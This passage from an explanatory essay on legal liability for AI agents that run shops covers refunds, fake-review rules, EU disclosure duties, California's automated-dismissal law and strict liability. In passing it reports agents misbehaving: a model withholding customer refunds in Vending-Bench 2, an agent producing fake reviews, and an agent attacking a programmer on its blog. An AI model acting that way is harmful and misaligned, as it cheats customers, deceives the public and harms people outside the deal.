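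The owner most likely owes the refund as well. If the goods were faulty or the shop's terms allowed returns, the customer was entitled to the money anyway, and a breach of contract doesn't depend on what the owner knew. If the customer bought something because the agent had promised a refund, the case resembles Moffatt's and depends on whether the owner took reasonable care. An owner who went on holiday and left nobody reading the messages would have difficulty showing this. The customer's case is weakest if the agent promised the refund after the sale and the customer had no other right to it, because courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift.

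The owner answers for the review to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Its 2024 rule on consumer reviews forbids businesses from creating reviews by people who don't exist, whether or not the owner knew about them. To impose a fine, however, the agency has to show that the business knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances made this plain. The owner's ignorance might therefore prevent a fine, but it would not make the review lawful. Ignorance would also be hard to claim if the shop's logs showed earlier fake reviews.

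The maker of the software can be liable too. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a court in Hangzhou ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) over mass-produced fake endorsements. They also had to stop the service, according to *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). The service was apparently meant for writing such posts, so the developer of a general model would have a stronger defence.

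### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Amendments passed in July 2026 postponed other parts of the act but left most of Article 50 in place (Ropes & Gray, *You talkin' to me*).

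The act defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider of Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, is probably Andon Labs, even though Google made the model. Andon Labs would therefore have to make sure that job applicants and suppliers know they are writing to an AI.

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, publishers must also label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An approval gate can therefore replace the label, but this serves readers well only if the reviewer reads the text. Providers must also mark synthetic text, sound and images as AI-generated. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* adds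 that systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. As enacted, it forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies only if someone intended to mislead, so an operator who never thought about disclosure may have a defence. It probably doesn't cover Luna's job interviews, because they took place by phone and Luna wasn't selling anything.

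Australia's 2026 commercial radio code requires broadcasters to disclose AI presenters to listeners. The code binds licensed commercial broadcasters, so it would not cover internet-only stations such as Andon FM's.

### Dismissal by software

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using the same data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't confirm the system's output, the employer may not use it. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law too broadly, as a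 ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

The employer must also give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person confirmed the result. On request, the employer must describe the employee's own data that the system used.

The August dismissal at Andon Market would probably have met the main requirement, because people reviewed Luna's recommendation and could compare it with the attendance records. Andon Labs would still have had to send the notice.

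The act doesn't define "primarily". But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An operator whose agent schedules the shifts, records the lateness and proposes the dismissal would find it very hard to prove that it did not rely primarily on the agent.

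Enforcement may be the act's weak point. The penalty is $500 per violation, according to the official summary on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The act gives employees no separate right to sue, although they may try to use another California law that lets them enforce labour rules. A reviewer could also approve a decision without comparing it with the evidence, so someone would need to check that the comparison was made.

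SB 947 does not cover job applicants. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### Operator, developer, harness maker or platform?

An operator usually buys the model from one company, may get the harness from another and trades on a third company's website. Each of them controls something that might have prevented the harm, and each has a reason to point to the others:

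| Party | What it controls | Its best argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Goal, budget, accounts, decision to keep the agent running | It can't retrain the model |
| Model developer | Training and built-in safeguards | It doesn't know what the operator asked for |
| Harness maker | Tools, memory, available approval gates | The operator chose the settings |
| Platform | Access to accounts and removal of posts | It didn't write the content |

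California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and comparative fault, meaning how much each party, including other defendants, contributed to the harm.

Claude Opus 4.6 withheld refunds in Vending-Bench 2, and it could be hard to divide the blame between Andon Labs, the operator that wrote the instruction to do whatever it takes, and Anthropic, the developer that trained the model. It would count against Anthropic if most other models paid the refunds under the same instruction, and against Andon Labs if Opus 4.6 paid them under a milder one, but a customer who is owed $3.50 can't commission tests to find out.

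It makes sense to let customers claim from the operator first, so that they don't have to find out who built what. The Hamm court took this approach when it held Aesthetify responsible for an outside firm's work too. Aesthetify might be able to recover its costs from that firm under their contract. The ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity also fits this approach, since the judges treated a shopping agent as its user's tool.

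Customers have fewer legal claims against the other parties. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A 2024 EU directive makes producers liable for defective software that comes onto the market after December 9, 2026, even without proof of carelessness. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as an unpaid refund. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which might include some of the harnesses that individuals use.

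### Should operators pay even when they were careful?

Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for an activity pays for the harm it causes, and the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Much of an agent's business already works this way, because a company that breaks a contract generally owes damages however careful it was. The dispute is mainly about people who never agreed to deal with the agent, such as Scott Shambaugh, a programmer an agent attacked on its blog.

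Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, and hold the deployer liable for what they do, just as a company is liable for inaccuracies by writers it hires. This comes close to strict liability, since an employer is often liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work even if it supervised the employee well. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed full strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, who could not have escaped it by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The proposal never became law, and it would have kept a fault-based rule for other systems, probably including most of those that run shops.

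Strict liability also gives operators a reason to consider whether an agent is worth running. Suppose an agent earns its operator $300 a month but, despite reasonable precautions, costs strangers $400 in wasted time and corrections. If the operator is liable only for carelessness, the agent keeps running and the strangers bear the loss. If the operator has to pay the $400, running the agent loses $100 a month, so the operator will probably restrict it or switch it off.

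The Hangzhou Internet Court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, as Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that if people are liable only when they are careless but the suppliers of machines are always liable, businesses may keep using people even where machines would do less harm. He would have courts judge a machine's conduct by a standard of care, as they do a person's.

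The Hangzhou court's concern is weaker for shops, because the operator chooses what the agent may do and keeps the profit. Abbott's objection is stronger, but it assumes that agents cause less harm than people in the same job, and nobody has made that comparison for a shop or a publication. Until someone does, the case for making operators compensate strangers their agents harm seems better, as long as courts reduce the payment when the victim deliberately provoked the agent.

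Neither rule helps a victim who can't find the operator or collect any money. The person behind the attack on Shambaugh came forward only anonymously, and Tally started with $100. Compulsory insurance, or a duty on platforms to know who is behind an agent's account, would help these victims more than a different standard of fault.
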